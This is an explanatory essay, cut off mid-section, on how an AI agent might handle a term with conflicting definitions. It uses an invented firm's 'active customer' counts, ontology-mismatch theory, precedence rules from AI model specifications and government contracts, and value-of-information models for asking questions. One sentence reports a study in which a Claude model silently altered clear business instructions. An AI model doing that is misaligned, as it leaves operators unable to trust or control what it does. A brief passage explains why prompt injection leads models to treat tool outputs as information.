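# How an AI agent should act when the same term carries conflicting definitions

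## What it means for one term to have conflicting definitions

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a database or an email account. It has to interpret the words in its task, and a term has conflicting definitions when the agent has access to two or more definitions of it that give different results for the task. Organisations often define the same term more than once. For example, a sales team, a product team and a legal department may each have written a definition of "active customer" for its own purpose, without the others in mind.

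Engineers who combine databases have dealt with this problem for decades. It takes a new form for an agent, which may read its instructions, the documentation and the database within the same minute and then act on them. There are four main views of what should happen. The agent could choose by a rule fixed in advance, ask, or go ahead and report the conflict, or the organisation could settle its definitions before the agent starts.

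### An invented example

Suppose a firm has 10,000 customers, and its agent can access three definitions of "active customer." One is in the data dictionary, the document that explains the terms and columns in the firm's database.

| Where the definition stands | A customer is active if | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | the customer made a purchase in the last 90 days | 6,200 | 3,800 |
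| The data dictionary | the customer logged in during the last 30 days | 4,800 | 5,200 |
| The status flag in the database | nobody has cancelled the contract | 8,900 | 1,100 |

The agent has two tasks: to report how many customers are inactive, and to email each of them an offer.

The three definitions use different criteria, not stricter or looser versions of the same one. Someone who bought something two months ago and has not logged in since is active by the instructions but inactive by the data dictionary. Someone who logs in every morning but last bought something a year ago is inactive by the instructions but active by the data dictionary. At least 5,200 customers are inactive under some definition, because that many are inactive by the data dictionary alone. At most 1,100 are inactive under all three, because only that many are flagged inactive. So however the groups overlap, the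 choice of definition changes the status of at least 4,100 customers.

Two definitions can also conflict when they produce the same count. Each might yield 3,800 inactive customers but pick out different people. The report would be the same under either definition, but under one of them the emails would go to the wrong people.

### The formal test

The most exact account of this situation comes from research on text-to-SQL, the translation of a question in ordinary language into a database query (SQL is the standard language for such queries). Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, a benchmark for text-to-SQL agents, start from a database D, a question q and a body of supplied knowledge K, whose elements are pieces of evidence that may help to interpret q. S is the set of all valid queries on D, no two of them equivalent. Then:

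f(q, D, K) = { s ∈ S : s correctly answers q on D given K }

The question is ambiguous if this set has two or more members, and unanswerable if it has none. Two queries are non-equivalent if they return different results on some possible state of the database.

In the invented firm, q is "How many customers are inactive?" One query counts customers without a purchase in the last 90 days, another counts those without a login in the last 30, and a third counts those whose flag shows a cancelled contract. Each is arguably correct, so the set has three members. Sullutrone and colleagues call this ambiguity Conflicting Knowledge, meaning that K contains several non-equivalent pieces of evidence for interpreting the same concept. The flag belongs to D and only the other two definitions belong to K, but the test counts correct queries regardless of where their definitions come from.

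A question is ambiguous if its readings give different results in some possible state. It would still be ambiguous if the three counts happened to coincide one Monday, because Tuesday's purchases could separate them again. But the agent's answer on Monday would be right under every definition. Conflict is narrower than ambiguity because the definitions must give different results for the task at hand. Sullutrone and colleagues apply a similarly strict standard when they build test questions, discarding those whose two readings return the same result on the actual database.

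The weak point of the test is the word "correctly". The newer definition builds on one that Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues published in 2024 in *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!*, which referred to "acceptable" queries instead of correct ones. They asked two people to apply it to 272 questions from KaggleDBQA, a public collection of database questions. At least one of the two marked 112 questions as ambiguous, but the two people agreed on the label for only about 62% of the whole set. Floratou and colleagues took this as a sign that the definition needs refinement, perhaps by weighing how likely each reading is.

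Conflicting definitions avoid part of this difficulty because both readings are already written down, whereas the two annotators often had to think up the second one themselves. It is still unclear whether each definition has a rightful claim to govern the task. If K also contained a sentence saying that the instructions prevail over every other source, only one query would be correct and the ambiguity would be gone. The same would be true if the user replied that she meant logins. Much of the disagreement about agents is over whether placing a definition in the instructions already implies that the instructions prevail over other sources.

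### Problems that look similar

A vague term has no sharp boundary in any source. Sullutrone and colleagues give the example "List recent courses", where nothing fixes how recent a course has to be. Many cut-offs would be acceptable and nobody has written any of them down, so the term is ambiguous, but no sources conflict.

A definition is missing when a question depends on one that nobody supplied. For example, a user may ask for grades in alphabetic notation when the database stores numbers and no source contains the conversion. Sullutrone and colleagues class this question as unanswerable because the conversion is a matter of policy that the agent cannot infer from the information it has.

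An outdated document is harder to tell apart from a real conflict. Suppose the firm had once counted purchases over 180 days, then shortened the period to 90 but left an old handbook page in place. Two definitions would be on file, but only one would be in force. A superseded definition can look exactly like a current one, and the only way to tell is to find out whether anyone withdrew it. In the invented firm, however, all three definitions are in current use.

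A factual disagreement is about what happened. For example, the billing system may record a purchase by a customer in June while the sales log has none since March. Both sources can use the same 90-day definition and still disagree about whether this customer meets it, so refining the definition won't help. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) draws a similar distinction, taken from the management literature, between imprecise definitions and inconsistent information.

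The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme that Cattan and colleagues devised in 2025 for search results that disagree. Under this scheme, the system should combine the answers if a question has several valid ones, present the viewpoints neutrally if the topic is contested, prefer the newest information if some pages are stale, and ignore a page if it is false. Conflicting definitions most resemble the case of several valid answers, which the scheme calls complementary information. Cattan and colleagues found that telling a model the correct type of conflict raised the share of responses with the expected behaviour by about 24 points. But in Khatri and colleagues' tests from October 2026, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the right label out of five for only 70% of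 406 queries.

### Ontology mismatch

In the 1990s, researchers who wanted separately built databases and knowledge systems to exchange data found that common formats were not enough, because the systems divided up the world differently. They used the word "ontology" for a system's explicit account of the concepts in a domain, their names and their relations. An ontology mismatch is a difference in how two systems divide up, name or define the things they describe.

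*An Analysis of Ontology Mismatches; Heterogeneity versus Interoperability* (Visser, Jones and colleagues, 1997) traces such mismatches to two stages in building an ontology. The builders first decide what there is in the domain (conceptualisation), then write it down in terms and definitions (explication). If one system divides animals into mammals and birds and another into carnivores and herbivores, the mismatch is in conceptualisation, and rewording will not remove it. Two systems that both recognise large seagoing craft, but call them ships and vessels respectively, differ only in explication.

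Visser and colleagues split a written definition into three parts: the term T, the defining condition or definiens D, and the concept C that the author had in mind. Two definitions can agree or differ in each part, which gives eight combinations. If everything agrees there is no mismatch, and if nothing agrees the definitions have nothing to do with each other, so six remain. They name each one after the parts that differ. Conflicting definitions of one term have the term in common by construction, which leaves three:

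| Mismatch | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D | the condition | A bishop's mitre, as the headgear of a bishop or as a deeply cleft ecclesiastical hat |
| CD | the concept and the condition | "Mitre" as a bishop's headgear or as a joint in woodwork |
| C | the concept only | "Red mitre", in both systems a mitre that is red, but a hat in one and a piece of wood in the other |

In CD and C mismatches, one word stands for two concepts. Klein's *Combining and relating ontologies* (2001) gives the example of "conductor", which means one thing in music and another in electrical engineering. Ozturk Birim and colleagues give an example from business, where an employee worried about "the promotion" may be thinking of an advertising campaign or a better job.

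Context usually protects people from such confusions, but it can fail when one system passes the word to another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical power cut in which one agent manages the grid and another writes the public announcements. The grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", in the engineering sense that it is no longer about to fail, although it cannot yet carry a full load. The communications agent takes "stable" to mean repaired and announces that residents may use power as normal. Demand surges and the substation goes down again. Neither agent had access to both meanings, so neither could notice the conflict. The agent in the invented firm is better placed to notice one because it can read all three definitions.

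Visser and colleagues tentatively rank the CD mismatch, in which one term covers two concepts, among the manageable ones, because renaming one of the terms resolves it. They leave open how difficult a D mismatch is. One can argue that both definitions describe the same concept and treat them as equivalent, or argue that the different conditions reveal different concepts and keep them apart. Their example is the human being, defined either as a featherless biped or as an animal that laughs. Klein is less optimistic about homonyms and says that resolving them takes human knowledge. I think the two views are compatible if detecting a homonym is treated as a separate problem from repairing it, because renaming is easy for someone who already knows that there are two concepts.

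Klein also describes the scope mismatch, which closely fits the invented firm. Two classes seem to represent the same concept, but their members overlap without being identical. The standard example is "employee", which different administrations count slightly differently. Klein says software cannot resolve such differences without the knowledge and decisions of a domain expert.

The difference between the purchase rule and the login rule is most naturally a D mismatch, and in Klein's terms a scope mismatch, because both rules seem meant to identify customers who still have dealings with the firm, using different evidence. The flag has a CD mismatch with the other two definitions, meaning that one word is used for two concepts, because it records a legal relation rather than behaviour. A customer who signed a three-year contract and forgot about it within a week is still active by the flag.

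This sorting can be disputed. The sales team may have meant "people who pay us" and the product team "people who use the product", in which case those are also two concepts. Visser and colleagues concede that the answer ultimately depends on descriptions in natural language, and a dictionary entry that reads "login in the last 30 days" gives the condition without the concept. Someone has to decide which condition better captures the concept if the teams share one, or which concept the person who set the task had in mind if they don't.

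Conversion does not resolve the conflict in either case. Miles and kilometres are easy to reconcile because a formula links them, but Visser and colleagues found a harder case in two ontologies of student records. Cardiff's "passed" covered both students who had passed the year and those the university deemed to have passed, for instance after an illness, while Liverpool kept the two groups separate. Liverpool's records can be translated into Cardiff's terms, with some loss, but Cardiff's records lack the information needed to translate them into Liverpool's. In the invented firm, translation fails in both directions because purchases cannot be worked out from login dates, or logins from purchases.

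### What the agent can do

The agent can respond to the three definitions in four ways. It can make a silent choice, acting on one definition without telling anyone that another exists. It would then report only that 3,800 customers are inactive, or 5,200, or 1,100. It can ask someone a clarifying question to learn which meaning is intended, and wait for the reply before it counts or emails anyone. It can act and add a disclosure of the conflict, the definition it used and the difference that choice makes. Or it can give the results under every definition, listing all three figures with the condition for each.

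How the agent chooses a definition is separate from what it tells the user. For example, it can follow a preset rule for which source prevails when sources disagree, with or without telling the user that it did so. If the firm has already settled on one definition, the agent may have no conflict to respond to. A firm can do this in a semantic layer, which is software between users and a database that stores one agreed definition of each term and turns it into queries.

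Reporting results under every definition works better for the count than for the emails. The agent can provide three numbers or three lists of recipients, but each customer either receives the offer or does not. Emailing everyone who appears on any of the lists would still mean choosing a definition, a fourth one under which a customer is inactive if they meet any of the three sources' definitions.

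## The case for choosing by a rule of precedence

Most organisations already have some sense of which documents outrank others. A signed contract outranks an email about it, and a policy that the board approved outranks a page on the staff wiki. Supporters of a rule of precedence want someone to write that order down and the agent to apply it whenever definitions conflict. Under that order, only one of the invented firm's three definitions applies, so the agent doesn't need to ask which to use.

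Asking users which definition they mean can also make reports inconsistent. Suppose a sales manager requests the number of inactive customers in March. The agent asks what she means by "inactive", learns that she means customers who made no purchases, and reports 3,800. In April a product manager requests the same report, says it should count customers who did not log in, and receives 5,200. The firm now seems to have lost 1,400 active customers in a month, even if no customer's behaviour changed. Under a fixed rule the two figures would be comparable, even if the rule had picked the less useful definition. If the firm later wanted a different definition, it could change the rule once instead of correcting every answer.

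OpenAI defends explicit rules on similar grounds in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company points out that a model rarely has information about a user's full situation or what will happen to its answer. Even a model that could work out the right behaviour with enough research would be quicker with specific guidance, and more predictable because similar requests would get similar treatment. OpenAI adds that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more on their own.

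### Four possible orders

A rule of precedence is simple to apply if it ranks every pair of sources. The agent uses the definition from the highest-ranking source that defines the term. If two sources tie for the highest rank, the rule gives no answer. Choosing the rule is harder, because there are several reasonable ways to rank sources. Lawyers have long used three of them to reconcile statutes: *lex superior* (the higher law prevails), *lex posterior* (the later one) and *lex specialis* (the more specific one). In software, a fourth is to trust what the code computes over what anyone has written about it.

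Ranking by authority depends on who issued each definition. The firm deployed the agent and wrote its instructions, so the purchase rule prevails and 3,800 customers are inactive. But a firm has more than one kind of authority. If management put a data office in charge of the data dictionary, an employee might reasonably rank the dictionary above a prompt that one developer wrote.

To rank definitions by recency, the agent needs to know when each one was last changed. Suppose a developer last edited the agent's instructions in January, the data office revised the dictionary in June, and the rule behind the status flag is five years old. The agent then uses the dictionary's definition and counts 5,200 customers as inactive. It has to compare the dates of the definitions rather than the dates of the data, because the database may update the flag's values every night even though the rule behind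 them is the oldest of the three.

Specificity is harder to apply here. One definition is more specific than another if it covers a narrower range of cases, as "active customer, for email campaigns" does compared with "active customer". None of the three definitions has a label like that. One could call the instructions the most specific because the developer wrote them for this agent, or the flag because it belongs to a single column of the table the agent has to query. If the dictionary had a separate entry for email campaigns, specificity would select that entry for the emails, but the report would need another definition.

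The argument for following the code is that documentation goes out of date unnoticed, whereas the code determines the figures people receive. Of the three definitions, only the flag is part of the database, and it gives 1,100 inactive customers. But a stored query that produces the firm's monthly report is also code. If that query counts purchases, it gives 3,800, and the agent needs a further rule for code that conflicts with other code.

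| What the rule ranks by | Definition that prevails | Inactive customers |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the agent | Purchase in the last 90 days | 3,800 |
| Recency of the definition | Login in the last 30 days | 5,200 |
| Specificity | Unclear: the purchase rule or the flag | 3,800 or 1,100 |
| What the database computes | Contract not cancelled | 1,100 |

So each of the three figures is correct under at least one sensible rule. An organisation can combine the criteria, but the order in which it combines them matters too. Let a(s) be the authority of a source s and t(s) the date of its definition. A common combination is that s prevails over s′ if

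a(s) > a(s′), or a(s) = a(s′) and t(s) > t(s′).

The firm's answer is 3,800 if it compares authority first and uses recency only to break ties, and 5,200 if it does the reverse. A fixed rule guarantees the same answer every time, but somebody must first choose the rule, and the case for precedence depends on having a reason beyond tidiness for that choice.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

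The best-known orders of precedence for AI systems are those that AI companies publish for their own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come from the document itself, and nobody can override them. Below them are system rules from OpenAI, then instructions from the developer who builds an application, then instructions from the user, and finally guidelines, which context is enough to override. Quoted text, tool outputs and the model's earlier replies have no authority.

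The model first gathers every instruction that might be relevant. It then drops those that conflict with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level instruction, those superseded by a later message at the same level, and those that seem to be mistakes. As in the formula above, authority comes first and recency breaks ties. Here, however, "later" refers to a message's position in the conversation, not the date the definition was written.

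If the user's intent is still unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess where it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. It should avoid trivial questions by assuming people want roughly what a reasonable person would want. An agent that can act on the world should be more careful, to limit the expected harm from misunderstandings it could not undo. It should lean towards asking before a consequential step if an instruction seems to conflict with the user's goal, the user may have made a mistake, or the source of an instruction is unclear. When two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing by default.

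For the invented firm, this would probably mean two different responses. The agent could report 3,800 inactive customers and state that it had counted purchases. It should hesitate before emailing the offer, because OpenAI lists sending emails among the side effects that a model should control. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a mailbox cleaned up, and the recommended reply is to show the user a list before unsubscribing from anything and to archive old messages instead of deleting them.

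OpenAI has revised the document more than once since then, and published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared that version with an older one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. He reports that a model facing an ambiguous request should now cover all the plausible readings if it can, and seek clarification as needed. OpenAI also moved control of side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade publication KIberblick, describes new guidance on context. Preferences the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. Where the context is unclear or an action is expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In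 OpenAI's example, an agent that pays invoices automatically stops to check when a supplier's bank details have changed.

Anthropic takes a looser approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It names three kinds of principal (parties whose instructions Claude should act on): Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, but Anthropic says this is not a strict hierarchy, since users have some protections that operators cannot remove. If an operator's instructions appear to conflict with a user's request because the operator did not foresee the situation, Claude should consider what the operator would most plausibly want. If two operator instructions conflict and one is more cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one.

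That last provision is a different type of precedence rule, because it ranks instructions by their consequences instead of their source. It doesn't settle the count, since 3,800 is no more cautious than 5,200. For the emails, it might mean using the definition with the shortest list of recipients, or sending nothing yet. Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It suggests that Claude look for a way to ask the question while it keeps working, or make choices that are visible and reversible, and save its pauses for just before a destructive step.

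Both companies describe how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 silently altered clear business instructions in 42.8% of 145 test prompts.

### From commands to definitions

These hierarchies settle who may tell the agent what to do, but the person with the most authority doesn't necessarily know the most about the database. The purchase rule is in the instructions, while the dictionary and the flag reach the agent through tools, which have no authority. Concluding from this that the purchase rule prevails would treat a definition as a command. A sales director can order an analyst to email every inactive customer, and the analyst should do it, but the director's rank is no evidence about what the status column records.

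The sentence "an active customer is one who made a purchase in the last 90 days" can be a stipulation or a description. A stipulation sets what the agent should count whenever the term comes up in this task. It is a kind of instruction, so a hierarchy of instructions can rank it. A description covers how the firm uses the term or what a column contains, and whether it is true doesn't depend on who wrote it.

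Suppose the developer had written, "Email the customers whose status flag is inactive, that is, those who have bought nothing in 90 days," and this description of the flag is wrong. The agent would email 1,100 people if it filtered on the flag and 3,800 if it filtered on purchases. Ranking sources by authority can't settle which filter to use, because the order and the false belief are in the same sentence from the highest-ranking source. If the data dictionary documents the column correctly, the agent could at least use it to discover the mistake, even though the dictionary has no authority over what the agent should do.

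Tool outputs rank low because attackers can hide commands in web pages and files, and a model that obeyed whatever it read would be easy to hijack. In the first version of its *Model Spec* (2024), quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, OpenAI told the model to treat instructions inside files and tool outputs as "information rather than instructions to follow". A dictionary entry is already information. An agent that disregarded it for lack of authority would also have to disregard the column names, and could not write a query. Anthropic likewise asks Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information, and to judge separately how reliable the source is. For example, Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but doubt a low-quality website.

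Someone who favours ranking by authority can reply that the dispute is about which quantity the firm wants, not what a column contains, and that a definition in the agent's instructions is good evidence of that. This is persuasive if the developer wrote the definition with this kind of task in mind, but less so if they wrote it months earlier for a revenue report and someone in another department is now asking about emails. A strict ranking can also give the wrong answer even when the user is clear. If she asks for customers who are inactive "in the sense of not having logged in", the developer's definition outranks hers, even though the developer almost certainly meant it as a default, not as a ban on counting logins. OpenAI's requirement to follow the spirit of instructions avoids that result, but the agent then has to judge what the developer intended.

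A firm can solve much of this problem by delegating authority. Under the *Model Spec*, a higher-level instruction can give authority to a source that otherwise has none, so the firm could write in the agent's instructions that the data dictionary defines all business terms. The dictionary's definition would then prevail because the firm chose it. This works best if the firm also removes the competing definition from the prompt.

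### The parallel in government contracts

US government purchasers have dealt with the same problem for much longer. A contract to build an office may consist of a price schedule, standard clauses, drawings and technical specifications, often written by different people, and these documents sometimes conflict. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, therefore contains order-of-precedence clauses. Clause 52.215-8 ranks the schedule (excluding any specifications in it) first, then representations and other instructions, then contract clauses, then other documents, exhibits and attachments, and finally the specifications.

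Clause 52.236-21, on construction drawings and specifications, combines a ranking with a duty to ask. If the two differ, the specifications govern. If there is a discrepancy within the drawings, the specifications or the figures, the contractor must refer it to the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, who decides in writing. A contractor that makes an adjustment without that decision does so at its own risk and expense.

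Where no clause settles a conflict, courts start by reading unclear text against whoever drafted it, so a contractor who relied on a reasonable reading can usually hold the government to it. The patent ambiguity doctrine makes an exception for obvious conflicts. A bidder has a duty to ask about these before bidding, and one who stays silent loses the claim even if its reading was reasonable. A hidden, or latent, ambiguity creates no such duty. In *Beacon Construction Co. v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims held that a bidder who meets an obvious and significant discrepancy cannot simply resolve it in its own favour. Otherwise a firm could underbid more careful competitors by pricing the cheaper reading, then demand extra payment for the expensive one.

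In *Hensel Phelps Construction Co. v. United States* (1989), the specifications and drawings conflicted, and the government argued that the contractor should have asked about the conflict. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such disputes, held that the contractor could rely on the contract's order-of-precedence clause because the clause had already resolved the conflict. This ruling is the best legal support for the view that an agent with a stated order of precedence need not ask about conflicting definitions.

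Several features of this law transfer well to an agent. A stated order of precedence removes the need to ask which definition applies, but without one, an obvious conflict calls for a question before anyone incurs the cost. Courts judge whether a conflict is obvious by what a reasonable contractor would have noticed, not by what the actual contractor noticed. For an agent, the equivalent would be what a competent analyst would notice in the same documents. The conflict in the invented firm is obvious by that standard, because one definition of the term relies on purchases and the other on logins.

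The doctrine gives bidders an incentive to ask by making those who stay silent pay, but an agent has no money to lose. A wrong email harms the firm and its customers, so any pressure on the agent to inquire has to come from training or from the people who deploy it. Reading an unclear text against its drafter doesn't help either when the drafter is the firm that wants the answer. The practical burden of asking also differs, because a bidder may have weeks to send in its questions, while an agent might meet a dozen conflicts in a morning.

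Contract law also distinguishes commands from descriptions. The precedence clauses mostly settle what the contractor must build. If the contract describes the ground as clay and the contractor strikes rock, a separate clause on differing site conditions, 52.236-2, applies instead of the ranking of documents. It requires the contractor to give the contracting officer prompt written notice before anyone disturbs the site. An agent is in much the same position when it finds that a column holds something other than what its instructions describe.

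### Where a rule runs out

Some conflicts are between sources of equal rank. The data dictionary might define "active customer" differently on two pages, or a single prompt might define it differently in two paragraphs. OpenAI's tie-breaker compares messages, so it cannot choose between two definitions within one message. The firm could add another tie-breaker, such as the order of the paragraphs. The agent would then choose the same definition every time, but there would be no reason to think it was the one the firm wanted.

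An official document can also be out of date. If the firm replaced its 90-day rule last spring and nobody updated the agent's instructions, an agent that ranks definitions by authority will apply the old rule until someone notices. The error is easy to correct once found, but hard to find because the figures are consistent from month to month. Ranking by recency would catch the change, but it could also lead the agent to adopt a careless edit or an unapproved draft.

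The most common difficulty may be that the organisation has never said which source takes precedence. Each agent then has to invent its own order, and the argument from consistency no longer holds. One agent may use the definition in its prompt and another the one in the database, and each can say it followed a rule, even if neither discloses that it chose between conflicting definitions.

Defenders of precedence can answer much of this by writing the limits into the rule, as the construction clause does. A version for the invented firm might run as follows:

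1. Use the meaning that the user states in the request, if she states one.
2. Otherwise use the definition in the agent's instructions, unless another source shows that the firm has withdrawn it.
3. Otherwise use the current entry in the data dictionary.
4. Stop and ask if two sources of equal rank conflict, if an instruction misdescribes the data, or if the agent is about to take a step that it cannot reverse and the choice of definition would change who is affected.

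Under this rule, the agent reports 3,800 inactive customers without asking the user which definition to use. It asks before sending the offer, because the choice of definition changes the status of at least 4,100 people. The user answers one question instead of two, at the step where a mistake would reach customers.

The improved rule gives up some of the simplicity that made precedence attractive. Under a plain ranking, the agent can read the highest source and stop. To apply the fourth step, it also has to read the lower-ranking sources, notice that they disagree and estimate how much the disagreement matters. OpenAI seems to accept a similar limit on its own rules. Its announcement of the October version, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for good judgement in situations that a model's instructions do not explicitly address.

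## The case for asking before acting

A rule of precedence selects a source, but the user may have had a different source's definition in mind. In the invented firm, all three definitions of "active customer" are in writing, but no document records which one the sales manager meant when she requested the mailing this morning. She could tell the agent in a sentence, while further searching would probably just turn up more definitions.

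A request to book a flight to London may leave out the traveller's budget, preferred departure time and tolerance for layovers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *Value of Information*, argue that even a very capable model cannot supply these details without outside input. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) makes the related point that a model may give a reasonable answer to a factual question and still miss the reading the user had in mind. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built a test around missing information. They removed or obscured details in coding and database tasks, and kept only the gaps that an agent could not fill by looking up the answer or guessing. An agent could complete these tasks only by asking the right questions, which the tested models often failed to do.

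Most people who hold this view would let the agent skip some questions. If the firm has told its staff that the data dictionary governs, the manager probably means the dictionary's definition, and a question would waste her time. They differ from supporters of precedence mainly over how confident the agent can be in its guess and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### How the idea developed

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was middling, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. Horvitz derived the two thresholds from the value of each outcome to the user. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted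 action, but acting without asking is better when the user wants the action, so asking is best at middling probabilities.

LookOut only had to decide whether to ask, because its question was always much the same. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, studied which question to ask. They collected 77,097 examples from StackExchange, a network of help forums, in which someone posted a problem, a reader asked for a missing detail and the poster supplied it. They ranked candidate questions by the expected value of perfect information, an idea from decision theory:

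value of question q = Σ P(answer a, given the post and q) × U(post with a added)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and U measures how complete the post would be with that answer. In the paper's example, someone needs help with settings on Ubuntu, an operating system. It is worth asking which version of Ubuntu the person has, because the answer would probably help and the person can probably give it. The make of the wifi card is easy to report but unlikely to help. Asking whether the person runs one exact version, down to the build number, will probably get a "no" that leaves almost every possibility open.

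*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found that more than half of a large sample of Google search questions had several plausible answers, often in ways that people noticed only after some research. For example, the first Harry Potter film "came out" on 4 November 2001 at its London premiere and on 16 November in cinemas. The paper proposed listing every plausible answer with a reworded question that it fitted, so that the user did not have to answer further questions. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead paired 5,653 of these ambiguous questions with a clarifying question for the user.

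Listing every answer does not help with the mailing, so the agent has to decide whether a question is worth interrupting the user. Rao and Daumé's formula is not enough to decide this, because it leaves out the burden of asking. Dong and colleagues' agent estimates how much an answer would improve its action, subtracts the user's effort, and asks only if the result is positive.

### When a question is worth its cost

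The calculation for conflicting definitions needs only four quantities. Let p be the probability that the user means the most likely definition, L the loss if they don't, and c the loss from asking a question. Let r be the probability of getting a reply that identifies the right definition.

If the agent acts at once on the likeliest definition, its expected loss is

(1 − p)L

If it asks first, it incurs the cost c whatever happens. With probability r it learns the right definition and loses nothing more. Otherwise it knows no more than before and falls back on the likeliest definition. Its expected loss is

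c + (1 − r)(1 − p)L

Asking is better if the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

r(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the agent puts the probability that the manager means the purchase rule at p = 0.6. A question takes 5 minutes of her time, and she is at her desk and knows what she wants, so r = 1. If the agent reports a single figure and it is wrong, someone has to discover the mistake and redo the work, which takes 20 minutes. Choosing without asking therefore has an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes, so asking is better at 5.

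If the agent reports 3,800 but also gives the other figures and their definitions, the manager can correct a wrong default in 5 minutes by reading the note and using another number. The expected loss falls to 0.4 × 5 = 2 minutes, so for the report, disclosing the alternatives is better than asking.

For the mailing, suppose that after a wrong choice the firm would spend 400 minutes dealing with complaints, apologies and offers it has to honour. The expected loss without asking is 0.4 × 400 = 160 minutes, compared with 5 minutes to ask.

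| Task | L | Without asking | Asking, r = 1 | Asking, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, silent choice | 20 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Report, with disclosure | 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Mailing | 400 | 160 | 5 | 85 |

The last column gives the expected losses if only half of the agent's questions get a useful reply. Asking about the report then loses 9 minutes, slightly more than the 8 lost by even a silent choice. Asking about the mailing still saves 75 minutes. Most of the remaining 85-minute loss comes from the assumption that the agent sends the emails anyway if it gets no useful reply, though it often doesn't have to.

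With these numbers, asking about the report cannot beat disclosure at any value of p, because the worst outcome of disclosure is no worse than asking the question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Its method, REVOIR, compares the value of asking with the value of acting and letting the user correct the result. When users could easily correct an answer, REVOIR often calculated no benefit from asking. Those users were simulated, however, and real people may correct mistakes less helpfully. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 people respond to an agent's plans for tasks such as routing and staffing. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact the agent needed to fix it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

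A rule of precedence affects p. If the firm has adopted a rule and its staff know about it, the agent might reasonably be 95% sure which definition the manager means. If it then chooses a definition for the report without asking, the expected loss is only 1 minute, and a question would be a nuisance. For the mailing, the expected loss is still 20 minutes, four times as long as asking takes.

### What the agent can estimate

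The agent can work out part of L. It can count the customers whose status depends on the definition, at least 4,100 in the invented firm, and it can tell that emails are harder to take back than a report. It cannot easily tell how much an unwanted offer annoys a customer or what the firm would pay to avoid that. Dong and colleagues set such values by hand, making a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal-guessing game. The firm would also have to set values by hand, even if it only sorted the agent's actions by whether a mistake would be minor or serious.

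*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides the burden of a question into three parts: notifying the person, the time they spend answering, and the delay to the task. In the paper's model, an agent that lacks information can search the records, ask someone, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the person is available with probability a in each period, the average wait is 1/a periods, so someone available half the time takes two periods on average to reply. An agent with other work loses little by waiting, so it may do best to ask at once, while one with nothing else to do may do better to search first. If the agent finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question. When several agents ask the same person, each question also delays the answers to the others.

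An organisation can estimate r by recording what happens to its agents' questions. The most relevant evidence from real users is in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of 21 health professionals querying a hospital database. The system asked for clarification in 42 exchanges, and 40 of these were resolved, 36 after a single round. About six in ten concerned which patients to include or how to define a measure, much like the problem with "active customer". This suggests a high r, although the participants had set aside time to respond as part of the study. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a single question got the reply "unknown" in about two thirds of 518 cases, because the simulated user had no preference on the point the agent raised. The chance of a useful reply therefore depends heavily on what the agent asks.

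The hardest input to estimate is p. Dong and colleagues ask the language model to state a probability for each possible intention. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues warn that there may be no trustworthy starting estimate of what users want, and that the probabilities a model assigns to text can shift with irrelevant features such as typos. Users' past answers would help. If they meant the purchase rule in 12 of the last 20 cases, 0.6 is a reasonable estimate. But an overconfident agent skips the question, so it doesn't collect these answers and may never learn that the user meant something else.

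Tang and colleagues measure the value of a missing fact without using a probability:

regret = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

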